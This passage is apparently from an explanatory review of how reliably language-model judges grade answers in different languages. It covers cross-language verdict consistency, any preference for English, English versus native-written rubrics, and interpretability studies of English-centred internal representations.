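| GPT-6.1 | 96.1% | 97.8% | 0.95 |
| Jev | 89.6% | 93.4% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.9% | 85.7% | 0.63 |

Jev, a model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts instead of writing text, cost about 3% as much as GPT-6.1 on this test. All three judges did far better than the 2025 average. The figure of 0.3 is out of date for checking answers that have an agreed key.

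Jev and Qwen also made different kinds of mistakes. In languages with little training text, 10.5% of Jev's verdicts were right in English and wrong in the other language, while only 1.4% changed the other way. Most of the new mistakes were wrong answers that Jev had rejected in English but accepted in the other language. Qwen mostly did the opposite and rejected right answers. A developer looking only at average scores might conclude that Jev was generous to these languages and Qwen harsh, when both may simply have understood them less well. The amount of training text isn't a reliable guide to how often verdicts change. Jev agreed with its English verdicts 77.5% of the time in Yoruba and 96.8% in Albanian, though both count as low-resource languages.

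Philosophy questions rarely have an agreed answer key, so grading them is closer to another test by Liu and colleagues, in which judges rated the quality of open-ended responses in 47 language varieties. GPT-6.1's ratings correlated at only 0.30 with human ratings, and when it chose between two responses, it agreed with the human preference 72% of the time. The responses weren't translations of one another, so the test can't show whether the verdicts depend on the language. But it does show that a judge can be nearly perfect at checking answers and still mediocre at rating quality.

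### Less accurate, or biased towards English

A judge is *less accurate* in Swahili than in English if it picks the better of two answers less often when both are in Swahili. It *favours* English if it tends to choose an English answer over a Swahili one because of the language.

A judge can read Swahili badly without favouring English, in which case it may guess, and its guesses may go either way. A judge that reads both languages well may still treat English as more authoritative. Favouring English does no harm if all the answers in a comparison are in Swahili, but poor accuracy in Swahili makes even that comparison unreliable.

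*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) measure both. Yin's paper introduces a test called Judge-LS.

| Study | What the judge sees | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and Liu | One correct answer, in each language separately | Consistency |
| Liu and colleagues | One right or wrong answer, in each language separately | Accuracy and consistency |
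| Zhou and colleagues | A right and a wrong answer in the same language | Accuracy |
| Zhou and colleagues | A right and a wrong answer in different languages | Preference for English |
| Yin | A better and a worse answer, both in English, Chinese or a mixture | Accuracy and changed verdicts |
| Yin | The same answer in English and in Chinese | Preference for English |

### Accuracy by language and subject

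Zhou and colleagues used exam questions from 57 subjects, which professional translators had put into 14 languages. They kept 11,478 questions and gave seven judges the right answer and one wrong answer to each. The judges included GPT-5.1 and two models trained specifically for judging.

The judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where some scored close to chance. They were less accurate in Chinese and Japanese than in Italian, although far more training text is available in Chinese and Japanese. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a language's closeness to English may matter as well as the amount of text.

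The gap between English and the other languages was smallest in mathematics and engineering and larger in the humanities and social sciences, with psychology, business and economics among the worst subjects. One ethics question asks what it means to call an action intrinsically permissible in the doctrine of double effect, a principle about when it is acceptable to cause harm as a side effect. The right answer is that the action is permissible apart from its effects, and a wrong one is that it is permissible only because of them. The two answers differ by a few words, so a judge that misreads one phrase can easily choose the wrong one.

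The researchers attribute the larger gap to cultural and social content. That is plausible, but humanities answers also contain more words to misread. To reduce this difference, the researchers removed questions whose options contained no text in the target language, such as bare numbers. The gap also depends on how well a judge does in English. Guessing between two answers is right half the time, so a judge that scores 95% on psychology questions in English can lose 45 points before it is guessing, while one that scores 70% on mathematics questions in English can lose only 20. Comparing subjects with similar English scores would better show whether culture is the cause.

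Zhou and colleagues also report that translating the answers usually harmed accuracy more than translating the question. However, their printed formulas for this comparison swap the two effects relative to their description, so the finding needs checking against the raw results.

### Preference for English varies by judge

Zhou and colleagues measured a judge's language preference by pairing an answer in English with one in another language, then reversing which of the two was right. A judge with no preference should be equally accurate both ways. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time when the right answer is in English and 70% of the time when it is in Swahili. It has chosen the English answer in 90% of the first set of comparisons and 30% of the second, or 60% overall, although only half of the right answers were in English. The 20-point difference between the two accuracy rates is its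 preference for English.

When the question was in English, most judges preferred English answers, despite instructions to ignore the language. When the question was in the other language, the judges differed. Aya still nearly always preferred English, while M-Prometheus (a judge trained on several languages) nearly always preferred the language of the question. The preference of its sister model, Prometheus 2, varied with the language of the question.

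Model judges may favour English because they favour familiar text. Zhou and colleagues tested this with *perplexity*, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. Perplexity explained part of the preference, but the language still made a difference after they allowed for it, especially for Yoruba. They acknowledge that noise in their perplexity figures could make the remaining effect look larger than it is.

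Yin found no general preference for English. He showed four judges a good answer in English beside its Chinese translation and allowed them to call a tie. They called one in 82 to 98% of cases. When they chose, every judge chose Chinese more often than English. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, chose Chinese in 15.0% of cases and English in 2.6%.

The two results are compatible. Yin tested different models and only one language besides English: Chinese, which has a great deal of training text. His judges could also call a tie, while those in *Fairness or Fluency?* had to choose, and a forced choice leaves more room for the language to affect an uncertain verdict. A developer can't know whether a judge favours English without testing it on the languages it will grade.

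### How often the verdict changes

The main part of Judge-LS starts from 419 instructions, each with two responses and an agreed label for the better one. Yin had GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, translate them into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English, and told it to keep every mistake, because correcting the worse response would make the label wrong.

Four judges compared the responses in all three versions and in both orders. The tie test brought the count to eight judgments per item for each judge, or 13,408 in total. Switching from English to Chinese or to the mixture changed 10.7 to 14.4% of the verdicts. All four judges were most accurate in English. DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy fell from 90.5% in English to 87.8% in Chinese, and GPT-4.1 Mini's fell from 78.8% to 72.8%.

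When the language changed to Chinese, 14.1% of GPT-4.1 Mini's verdicts switched between right and not right. Its strict accuracy, which gives no credit for ties, fell by 6.2 points, so about 10% of the verdicts got worse and about 4% improved. Since many of the changes cancel out, a model's average over hundreds of answers is more trustworthy than its verdict on any one answer.

Even in English, swapping the order of the two responses changed the winner in 9.3 to 15.0% of cases, about as often as changing the language did. Many of the verdicts that changed with the language may therefore have been close calls that any alteration would have reversed. But if that were the only cause, the reversals should have corrected about as many verdicts as they made wrong. Instead, all four judges were less accurate in Chinese by a statistically significant margin, so something about the Chinese versions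 made the task harder.

No bilingual reader checked the translations, so the changed verdicts could have come from either the judges' Chinese or the translator's. Yin's automatic check for missing text and changed numbers flagged 19 items. With those items excluded, 9.1 to 13.8% of verdicts still changed.

Before blaming the rubric for a low mark on the answer about *li*, a tester could regrade the answer several times in the same language, with small changes such as reordering the criteria, to see whether the mark is stable.

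### Voting among models

Fu and Liu proposed a simple fix, in which Llama, Qwen and Aya all judge each answer and the majority verdict counts. They compared the vote with the least consistent of the three models on each task. On yes-or-no verdicts, the vote raised kappa by 0.12 to 0.25 in four tasks and made almost no difference in the fifth.

The comparison with the worst model makes sense for a developer who can't tell which model is best. The vote does much worse against the best of the three, with a higher kappa in only two of the ten combinations of task and scoring method, both with yes-or-no verdicts. The researchers report no accuracy figures for the vote, and skewed data affects these kappas in the same way as the earlier ones.

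A cheaper approach is to use a second model only when the judge's confidence is low. Liu and colleagues sent GPT-6.1 the roughly 10% of verdicts in which Jev had the least confidence, which raised accuracy on the multiple-choice questions from 89.6% to 92.7%. Sending the same number of verdicts at random raised it only to 90.2%. The same method didn't change accuracy on comparisons of open-ended responses, which makes sense because GPT-6.1 was no better than Jev at that task.

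### A judge that revises its own verdicts

A more elaborate repair from June 2026 uses disagreement between languages as a reason to think again. In Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, it goes by the name SEMJ, for "self-evolving multilingual judge". It works as follows:

1. The judge translates the question and answer into several languages, normally giving four versions.
2. It judges each version separately and writes a short reason.
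3. A program calculates the share of pairs of versions that received the same verdict.
4. If the share is below 0.8, the verdicts and reasons go back to the judge, which tries again. It may do this for up to three rounds.

Four versions make six pairs. If one verdict differs from the other three, only three pairs agree, a share of 0.5. So with four versions, any disagreement triggers another round.

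Fu and Lu argue that languages give a judge complementary information. They counted an item as solved if the verdict was right in at least one language. The share of solved items rose as they added languages, and it rose more than when they sampled repeated verdicts in one language. But random mistakes would also raise this share, because the verdicts were yes or no, and when two of them differ, one must be right. The gains of the finished system are better evidence that the languages complement each other.

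| Judge and task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Kappa before | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ambiguous pronouns | 67.0% | 72.9% | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reading comprehension | 62.5% | 63.9% | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1, story endings | 94.6% | 96.9% | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, story endings | 92.5% | 95.2% | 0.44 | 0.54 |

The accuracy gains were modest but appeared in every test, including those with strong judges. Taking a majority vote across languages was much less reliable. On the pronoun task, it cut Qwen's accuracy from 67.0% to 50.4%, about the same as guessing.

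The kappas are harder to interpret. Half of the answers were wrong by design, and GPT-4.1 judged 94.6% of the story endings correctly. If it was that accurate in two languages, its verdicts could differ on at most 10.8% of the items, so their kappa should have been at least 0.78, but the reported figure is 0.29. The researchers may have calculated kappa on whether each verdict was right, which would reintroduce the skew that made the 2025 figures so low.

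More consistent verdicts were not always more accurate. As Fu and Lu allowed more rounds, the verdicts kept getting more consistent, but accuracy peaked after three rounds and then fell. When Mehrabi and colleagues compared ways of prompting a judge, asking for step-by-step reasoning gave the most stable scores across languages, but giving the judge an evaluator's role produced the closest match with human ratings. A developer who tunes a judge for consistency alone may end up with one that makes the same mistakes in every language.

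### When a changed verdict is correct

All of these tests and repairs assume that a translated answer deserves the same verdict as the original. This is reasonable for arithmetic and for facts in a passage, but it fails for questions like whether Tom knows how to ski. If the judge's verdict were no in English and yes in Japanese, SEMJ would try again, and the judge's kappa would improve if the new verdicts matched.

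The assumption may also fail for some of the humanities questions, which could partly explain why the gap is larger there. Even in a professional translation, a concept may not match the original. To check, researchers could ask educated speakers of each language to answer a sample of the questions without seeing the answer key. If Japanese speakers reject an answer that English speakers choose, the question doesn't belong in a test of consistency.

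## English rubrics and reference answers for work in other languages

Even a judge that gives the same verdict in every language applies criteria that someone else wrote. Those criteria and the reference answer are often in English, even when the answers being graded are not.

### What the official answer contributes

The exam-grading experiment in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (August 2026) traced nearly all of the rubric's effect on reliability to the official answer. Six model judges graded the same answers to twelve questions from Taiwanese national exams three times. Their reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric, 0.888 with the official answer but no criteria, and 0.628 with neither.

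These figures are *intraclass correlations* (ICC), which measure how much of the variation in scores comes from the answers and how much from the judges:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between judges + remaining variance)

The remaining variance includes chance and cases where one judge likes a particular answer more than the others do. An ICC of 1 means that it makes no difference who grades. Differences in leniency also lower the ICC, so two judges who rank every answer alike won't reach 1 if one of them always gives an extra mark. About 11% of the variation in scores is unrelated to which answer the judge is grading when the ICC is 0.888, and 37% when it is 0.628.

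The ICC can also be low because judges give every answer nearly the same mark, which leaves little variation between answers. This happened on six other questions, for which the exam boards had published little or no guidance: the ICC was only 0.466, although the judges' marks differed no more than usual. Removing the official answer from the twelve questions both moved the judges away from their earlier consensus and meant that some questions no longer separated good answers from weak ones. A mathematics question and a civics question still did so, because a judge could work out those answers without help. Questions that a judge could check only against the official answer kept about a third of their spread in marks.

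A question about *li* may be of this kind for a judge whose information about the word comes mainly from English sources. If the reference answer treats mourning rites as social convention, six judges could all give a low mark to an answer that doesn't, and the ICC would be high. In the exam study, the judges gave the official answers 99% of the available marks, so the reference answer in effect defines a perfect answer in the terms of its writer's tradition.

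All the grading was in Traditional Chinese, so the study doesn't show what happens when the reference answer is in a foreign language. No human marked the answers. Three of the twelve questions were essays with no official answer to remove, and the judges' scores for the six models' essays differed by no more than 4% of full marks, whatever guidance the judges had. Long philosophical answers are more like those essays than like answers to geography questions, so the result applies best to short questions about what a thinker held.

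### HealthBench in Spanish and Japanese

The best evidence on English criteria for answers in other languages comes from medicine. OpenAI's HealthBench test has 5,000 health conversations, with criteria that doctors wrote in English. In exploratory checks for *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) found that English responses to Spanish prompts often scored higher than Spanish responses, and that translating the rubrics into Spanish raised the average score of the Spanish responses. They therefore used only the English conversations.

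The English scores may have been higher because the model wrote better answers in English. That can't explain why translating the rubrics raised the Spanish scores, since the answers stayed the same, but the Spanish criteria could have been easier to meet in any language. To find out, someone would have to grade the English answers with the Spanish rubrics too. If their scores fell, the judge would be favouring answers in the rubric's language. If they rose as much as the Spanish scores had, the translation would only have made the criteria more lenient. Liu and colleagues describe the checks in two sentences and give no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

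In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 translate all 5,000 HealthBench conversations into Japanese, answer them in Japanese, and grade the answers against the original English criteria. They compared the results with the scores HealthBench's creators had published for the same model.

| What the criteria cover | Published score | Score in Japanese |
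|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.479 | 0.446 |
| Accuracy | 0.604 | 0.536 |
| Completeness | 0.393 | 0.329 |
| Context awareness | 0.381 | 0.343 |
| Communication quality | 0.762 | 0.637 |
| Following instructions | 0.631 | 0.395 |

(The researchers' text gives 0.586 for communication quality in Japanese, but their table gives 0.637.)

Hisada and colleagues conclude that the model kept its medical knowledge in Japanese and lost marks because the judge applied the English wording too literally. The scores are consistent with this, since accuracy fell by 11% and instruction following by 37%. They are also consistent with the model following instructions less well in Japanese, or with the translation making the instructions less clear. Grading the same answers with Japanese criteria would help separate these explanations, but the study didn't do this.

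The baseline is also a problem because only 3,931 of the 5,000 original conversations are in English, by Liu and colleagues' count. The Japanese scores come from a single run. The overall score fell by 0.033, less than any of its five parts did, so the two sets of scores may have been calculated slightly differently.

One example shows how hard it is to blame a lost mark on the rubric. A user with newly diagnosed diabetes asked what to eat, and the model suggested lean meat, fish, tofu and natto (fermented soybeans). The judge marked a criterion as unmet partly because the answer left out foods such as cottage cheese and Greek yogurt, which is a poor reason to mark down advice for someone in Japan. But the answer would have missed the criterion even if it had listed tofu instead of yogurt, because the criterion also required advice to eat more protein in order to feel full, and the model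 had recommended only a suitable amount of protein.

The researchers also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify whether each conversation and its criteria suited Japan. It rated 82.1% of the conversations as directly usable, but only 39.1% of the sets of criteria. Some criteria required an American or Russian hotline number for a suicidal user. Another concerned short-term, unsupervised use of a strong steroid that is available only on prescription in Japan. The gap is partly due to counting whole sets, since a single criterion may mean a set needs adjusting. The share of individual criteria that need changes could be much smaller. No Japanese doctor checked the classification.

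English criteria can also reveal real failures. LLM-jp-3.1, an open Japanese model, scored −0.062 overall. Scores can fall below zero because harmful statements and serious omissions lose points. When a user with sickle cell anaemia asked about painkillers, the model's answer named two common ones but left out doses and the danger signs that call for emergency care, omissions that a Japanese doctor would presumably object to as well.

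### Criteria that contain the disputed point

Most of the local problems in HealthBench are easy to fix. Japanese and American doctors mean the same thing by "protein", and anyone can replace a hotline number. But a criterion in ethics may depend on a point that the answer disputes.

*Judging the Judges* contains such a case. The question was whether anyone may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required a clear statement that nobody should, but the answer argued that doing so could be justified. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.99 and a DeepSeek model rated it 1.96.

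DeepSeek applied the rubric more faithfully. But someone who thinks children owe their parents a great deal might reject the rubric's verdict, and their answer would lose marks however well they argued. A judge that follows the rubric more closely is therefore harsher on answers from traditions the rubric writer didn't consider. Translating the criterion into another language wouldn't change its verdict.

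The two ratings also limit the finding that the choice of judge hardly matters once there is a rubric. The exam judges scored each criterion separately, while these two judges each gave a single rating for the whole list. In four training runs, they disagreed so strongly on a quarter of 25,600 answers that the researchers excluded those answers from training. GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in nearly all of these cases. A detailed rubric therefore doesn't guarantee agreement if each judge decides how much a missed criterion should lower the rating.

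### One criterion on ritual in three versions

Translating a criterion can have quite different effects from writing a new one in the other language. In the Chinese answer about the daughter, practising *li* shapes what she feels. Suppose an ethicist writes a criterion about this in English and a translator puts it into Chinese. A Chinese-speaking specialist in Confucian ethics then writes a new one without seeing the first. Each version is worth 3 points.

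| Version | Criterion | Likely mark |
|---|---|---|
| English | Says whether the ritual expresses the daughter's feelings or is a mere formality | 0 |
| Translated into Chinese | 說明儀式是在表達女兒的感情,還是徒具形式 | 0 |
| Written in Chinese by the specialist | 說明守禮與哀情的關係 ("Explains how keeping to *li* bears on grief") | 3 |

The English criterion offers two options, and the answer defends a third. A lenient judge might still award the points, but a strict one will find that the answer chooses neither. The Chinese translation of the criterion is accurate and has the same fault. It also translates "ritual" as 儀式 (*yíshì*, "ceremony"), which is the natural choice but narrower than 禮, so the answer's points about the daughter's relation to her family may now look irrelevant. Replacing 儀式 with 禮 would fix this, but the criterion would still offer only two options.

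The specialist's criterion can also be written in English, as the translation in the table shows. The improvement may therefore come from the specialist's knowledge of Confucian ethics, and the language of the criterion may make little difference. A tester could check this by grading the answer again with the specialist's criterion in English. If the mark stays at 3, the specialist's knowledge made the difference, and if it falls, the language matters too.

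Another specialist might write a criterion that the answer fails, such as requiring it to discuss sincerity. A rubric writer therefore needs at least two specialists to find out which readings are disputed.

### Criteria from native experts

Two projects have had native speakers write the criteria from the start. In *Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026), Saudi experts wrote 31 questions in Saudi dialect. One is about a sentence that literally tells someone to "blue the grocery", which means to dash to the shop. Before seeing any model's response, the experts settled the correct answer to each question, then broke it into criteria that each tested one thing.

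Human scorers marked the responses and deducted points for errors that a model had introduced:

score = 100 × (points for criteria met − penalties) / maximum points

A response that earns 20 of 40 points and then loses 30 in penalties scores −25. The four models averaged between 42.7 and 53.1. Of the 466 errors that the scorers recorded, 37.3% were misleading or unclear framing, such as the wrong tone or a lost nuance, and 11.2% were fabrications. The test includes the word *sanaʿ*, which describes someone who is well mannered and socially astute. A typical mistake is to explain it as "good" or "nice". An answer with that mistake would still meet an outsider's criterion such as "recognises the word as a compliment".

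The figure for framing needs some caution because Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues say this category depends most on the scorer's judgment, and they haven't yet measured whether two scorers agree. The scorers also wrote the penalties after reading each model's responses, so they could have been stricter with one model than another. The averages don't show how models cope with everyday dialect, because the researchers revised or dropped any question that a model answered perfectly.

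OpenAI used a similar method on a larger scale for a test of Indian languages and culture. *Introducing IndQA* (2025) reports that 261 experts wrote 2,278 questions in twelve languages, on subjects that include religion, law and ethics. They wrote them directly in languages such as Tamil and Hindi instead of translating them from English. Each question comes with weighted criteria, an ideal answer and an English translation "for auditability". A model judge decides which criteria a response meets. OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models had failed, so low scores are partly a result of this selection as well.

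Neither project graded the same responses with criteria written by an English-speaking outsider, so neither shows that native experts' criteria give more accurate marks. They do show that a developer can obtain native experts' criteria, even thousands of them. Neither publication states what language the criteria are in. OpenAI's experts are fluent in both English and the language of their questions, so they could have written the criteria in either.

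### Comparable scores and open criteria

Developers have good reasons to keep one English rubric for every language. It seems to put all the scores on the same scale, and far more people can inspect it than could inspect criteria in Odia or Kannada.

Scores are on the same scale only if equally good answers in two languages are equally likely to meet each criterion. "Warns against exceeding the daily dose" probably meets this condition, but "recommends cottage cheese" doesn't. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) proposes a similar division, with shared criteria for properties such as factual accuracy and language-specific criteria for properties such as politeness. Japanese and Korean, for instance, have honorific forms for showing respect.

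They propose this but haven't tested it, and it would be harder to carry out in philosophy. Even a neutral-looking criterion such as "Answers the main objection" requires graders to decide which objection is the main one. In the daughter's case, an English-speaking ethicist might choose the objection that she is pretending to feel something. A specialist in Confucian ethics might ask whether the rites can have their effect on someone who feels nothing.

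Writing separate questions and criteria for each language makes scores hard to compare across languages. OpenAI plans to use IndQA to track its models over time, but warns that scores in different languages aren't direct comparisons of ability, because the questions differ. A developer therefore can't use the test to learn whether a model is worse in Tamil than in Hindi. A shared English rubric would produce a number for that difference, but the developer wouldn't know how much of the gap came from the rubric.

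Shared English criteria are safer for ranking several models that all answer in the same language. If every model writes in Japanese, they will probably all lose points on a criterion about Greek yogurt, and their order may still be right. The ranking could be wrong if one model's Japanese reads like translated English, since that model would match the criteria more often than one with more natural Japanese.

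The case for open inspection is stronger. Shan and Shao warn that cultural bias can end up in formal criteria that people then treat as objective, and they want the criteria open to audit. Hisada and colleagues carried out such an audit of HealthBench, and found the foreign hotlines and the steroid partly because its criteria were public and in a language that researchers in Japan could read. If the criteria had been in Finnish, fewer outsiders would have noticed them.

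But people can inspect criteria in English without anyone grading in English. A developer can grade with the specialist's Chinese criterion and publish a translation, much as OpenAI keeps an English version of each IndQA question. An English reader could then see whether a criterion contains a verdict, as the one about bone marrow did, but couldn't tell whether the original used 儀式 or 禮, because both can be translated as "ritual". The translator can prevent this ambiguity by keeping the Chinese word and adding a gloss, as in "explains how keeping to 禮 (rites and proper conduct) bears on grief".

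## English in the model's internal representations and written reasoning

A judge that receives a Chinese answer and the specialist's Chinese criterion may still process both in a form close to English. Researchers look for this in the numbers a model computes between reading its input and writing its output, and in the reasoning a judge writes out before it gives a mark.

### Reading a middle layer

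A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer produces an updated list of numbers for every token, called a *hidden state*. Normally the model uses only the last layer's hidden states to predict the next token. It multiplies the state by a large table of numbers, the *unembedding matrix*, to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The token with the highest score is the most likely to come next.

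The *logit lens* applies this last step early, as if the model had to produce a word in the middle of its processing:

scores at layer l = W · norm(h)

Here h is the hidden state at layer l, "norm" rescales it, and W is the unembedding matrix. The lens returns the token with the highest score.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, used the lens on four open models while they wrote French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. When Llama 3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat on a calm lake, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*. It showed no English equivalents before grammatical words such as *du* and *le*. In a Dutch sentence, "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote *kweken* ("grow").

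The researchers then had each model write 720 sentences and counted the words whose English equivalent appeared in the lens's output. The Mandarin results are the easiest to interpret, because Dutch and English share some spellings, such as "water", and the lens can't show which language such a word belongs to.

| Model | Languages in its official training mix | Mandarin words with an English stage |
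|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya 23 35B | 23 | 41% |

The share falls as the number of training languages rises. Aya is the only one of the four models whose official training mix includes Mandarin. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but the figures suggest that training influences these *English-centred representations*, which are internal states closer to English words than to words of the language in use.

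### Steering with English vectors

The lens only reads a hidden state, so it can't show whether the English-like part makes any difference to the output. *Activation steering* tests this by changing the state. To make a model write about love, for example, a researcher subtracts its hidden state for "hate" from its state for "love" and adds the difference, called a *steering vector*, while the model is writing:

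v = h(love) − h(hate)

new h = h + γv

The number γ sets the strength of the push. If the text turns towards love, the vector has captured something that the model uses.

Schut and colleagues built steering vectors for 72 words in each of five languages and applied them to open-ended prompts such as "They adopted a", which could continue with "animal" or "daughter". They counted steering as successful if the sentence included the target word and didn't get stuck repeating words. Vectors built from English sentences generally worked best, even when the output was in another language. For instance, an English vector for "animal" would usually be better than a French one at making a model write about animals in French.

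This is stronger evidence than the lens provides, because the researchers intervened and saw an effect. They take it to mean that the models choose such words in English. Another explanation is that a model has learned from so much English that English sentences give a cleaner estimate of a direction that all its languages share. The vectors for one word in different languages were in fact fairly similar, though each also had a part specific to its language. The test measures only whether the target word appears, so it can't show which associations come with the word.

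In another experiment, they blended a model's state for "capital of Canada" with its state for the Dutch equivalent. Changing the proportions changed the language of the answer but had little effect on its accuracy. So these models can represent a fact partly independently of the language used to express it, at least when the fact is as simple as the name of a capital city.

### Shared features and other dominant languages

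A shared middle stage doesn't require English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on controlled mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They broke the models' internal activity down into *features*, recurring patterns that often correspond to something a person can name. To measure how multilingual a feature is, they calculated the entropy of its activity across the five languages:

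H = −Σ pₗ log pₗ

Here pₗ is the share of the feature's activity that occurs in language l. After rescaling, a feature equally active in all five languages scores 1, and one active only in Arabic scores 0. A feature whose activity is split evenly between French and German scores log 2 / log 5, or 0.43.

In the 12-layer models, scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. The same pattern appeared in a model trained without English. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that multilingual models form a shared middle stage whatever their main language, though they allow that models trained mostly on English may still lean towards English. Their own models had at most about 178 million parameters, and the largest Llama in the table above has nearly 400 times as many. Harrasse and colleagues also found the pattern in a Llama model with a billion parameters,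 which is still small.

A high score shows that a feature is active in several languages, but speakers of those languages may still mean different things by the words that activate it. A single feature could respond to 禮 (*li*), "ritual" and the French *rite* without representing the differences between them. A language-neutral representation could therefore be as much of a problem as an English one for someone grading an answer about *li*.

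Other studies have used the lens to find which language dominates in different models. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compared three models on translation. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) tested models with different main training languages, partly on questions about places and culture. *LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) used exam questions in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

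| Model | Task | Main language under the lens before the final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Translating English into Chinese | English |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 7B | Translating English into Chinese | Chinese |
| Aya 23 8B | Translating English into Chinese | English, with some Japanese and other languages |
| LLM-jp-3 | Questions in Japanese | Japanese |
| Qwen2.5 | Questions in Japanese | English |
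| Qwen3 32B | Exam questions in five languages | English |
| Bloom 7.1B | Exam questions in five languages | Mostly the language of the question, rarely English |

Chinese-LLaMA-2 is LLaMA 2 with further training on Chinese text, so additional training can apparently change which language the lens shows. LLM-jp-3, whose training data included a lot of Japanese, is less consistent than it appears in the table. The researchers put long passages in various languages before the questions to disrupt the model. With Japanese questions, its most stable internal language was Japanese in nine of the ten set-ups reported. With Chinese questions, its most stable internal language was English in six set-ups, Japanese in three and Chinese in one. Qwen2.5 got almost none of the Japanese questions right, so its row may reflect failure at the task rather than reasoning in English.

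Tamo and colleagues also measured how similar a model's hidden states were for an English question and its translation, with 1 as the maximum. In the middle layers, the similarity was 0.97 to 0.99 for Bloom and just under 0.9 to about 0.99 for Qwen3, depending on the language. Yet the lens mostly showed English in Qwen3 and hardly any in Bloom. Two models can therefore have equally similar hidden states for translations even when the lens shows words from different languages. However, Bloom answered only 16% of the exam questions correctly when everything was in the question's language, so its shared representations may capture little of the questions' meaning. The researchers compared questions only with their own translations, so it is unknown how similar the hidden states for unrelated questions would be.

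All of these models are open, because outsiders can't inspect the hidden states of a commercial judge such as GPT-6.1. Only the developers of the strongest judges can therefore use these methods to check whether those judges are English-centred.

### From the nearest word to the grade

These findings suggest an argument that English grading begins inside the judge, whatever language the rubric is in:

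1. When the judge reads 禮, the nearest readable word in its middle layers is English, perhaps "ritual".
2. So the judge is using the English concept of ritual.
3. So the mark it gives to an answer about 禮 depends on that concept.

Step 1 is plausible for models like Llama and less plausible for a model trained extensively on Chinese. None of the experiments above tested it on *li*, *dharma*, *Dasein* or *ubuntu*. They used words with good equivalents, such as "animal", "computer", "knife" and the names of the seasons. The closest case to an untranslatable term is the Arabic word *qalb*, "heart". Harrasse and colleagues observed that in the model trained on equal shares of the five languages, some Arabic features linked *qalb* to an older sense, "change", which the English word lacks. This is one example from one small model, but it shows that a model with a shared middle stage can also keep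 a connection specific to one language.

Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1, because the lens can only return tokens from the vocabulary, and the nearest token may be a poor match. In a toy model, each hidden state might contain just two numbers, one for ceremony and one for family ties. The word "ritual" is (1, 0), "kinship" is (0, 1), and the state for 禮 is (3, 2). The lens scores each word by multiplying its numbers by the state's and adding the results, so "ritual" scores 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3 and "kinship" scores 2. The lens returns "ritual", but the next layer receives (3, 2), which still includes the family ties. A state of (3, 0) would also return "ritual". The lens would be even less help with *ubuntu*. It might return "ubuntu", and nobody could tell from that whether the model was using Tutu's moral quality or Metz's principle.

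Researchers could test step 2 directly with Chinese passages in which 禮 and the narrower word 儀式 ("ceremony") support different conclusions. They would replace the model's hidden state for one word with its state for the other and see whether the model's conclusions changed to match. If the conclusions did change to match, the model would be keeping a distinction that the English word "ritual" blurs. If they didn't, but swapping the states for clearly different words did change the model's conclusions, the worry about English concepts would be better founded.

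Step 3 leaves out the other things that affect a mark. The answer may explain what it means by 禮, and later layers can use that explanation even if the model's first reading of the word was crude. A researcher can test whether the judge uses the explanation, without looking inside the model, by replacing it with one about etiquette, as suggested earlier. The step can also fail when the judge understands 禮 perfectly, because the criterion it has to apply may be badly worded.

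A more philosophical objection is that inner states are the wrong place to look for concepts. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* describes two norms, cross-linguistic consistency and folk consistency, that both apply to a model's verdicts. This fits the view that meaning is normative, so that having the concept of 禮 consists in using the word as its rules require, whatever happens inside the speaker. On that view, whether a judge has the concept depends on how correctly it applies 禮, regardless of whether its middle layers decode to "ritual" or to 禮.

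This is a good reason to test a judge first by the marks it gives. But nobody can test every case, and a judge that grades fifty answers well may fail on the next. Evidence about its hidden states could help predict where it will fail, or explain why an assistant gave matching verdicts in English and Japanese on knowing how.

### Separating the language of the story from the language of the reasoning

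A developer can tell a model judge to write its reasoning in Chinese, but can't choose the language of its hidden states. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) measured how the choice of reasoning language affects moral verdicts. Nine models judged 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese test. They judged each dilemma in all four combinations of story language and reasoning language, using English and Chinese.

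Suppose a model condemns the following shares of narrators (the numbers are invented):

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 45% | 37% |
| Story in Chinese | 42% | 36% |

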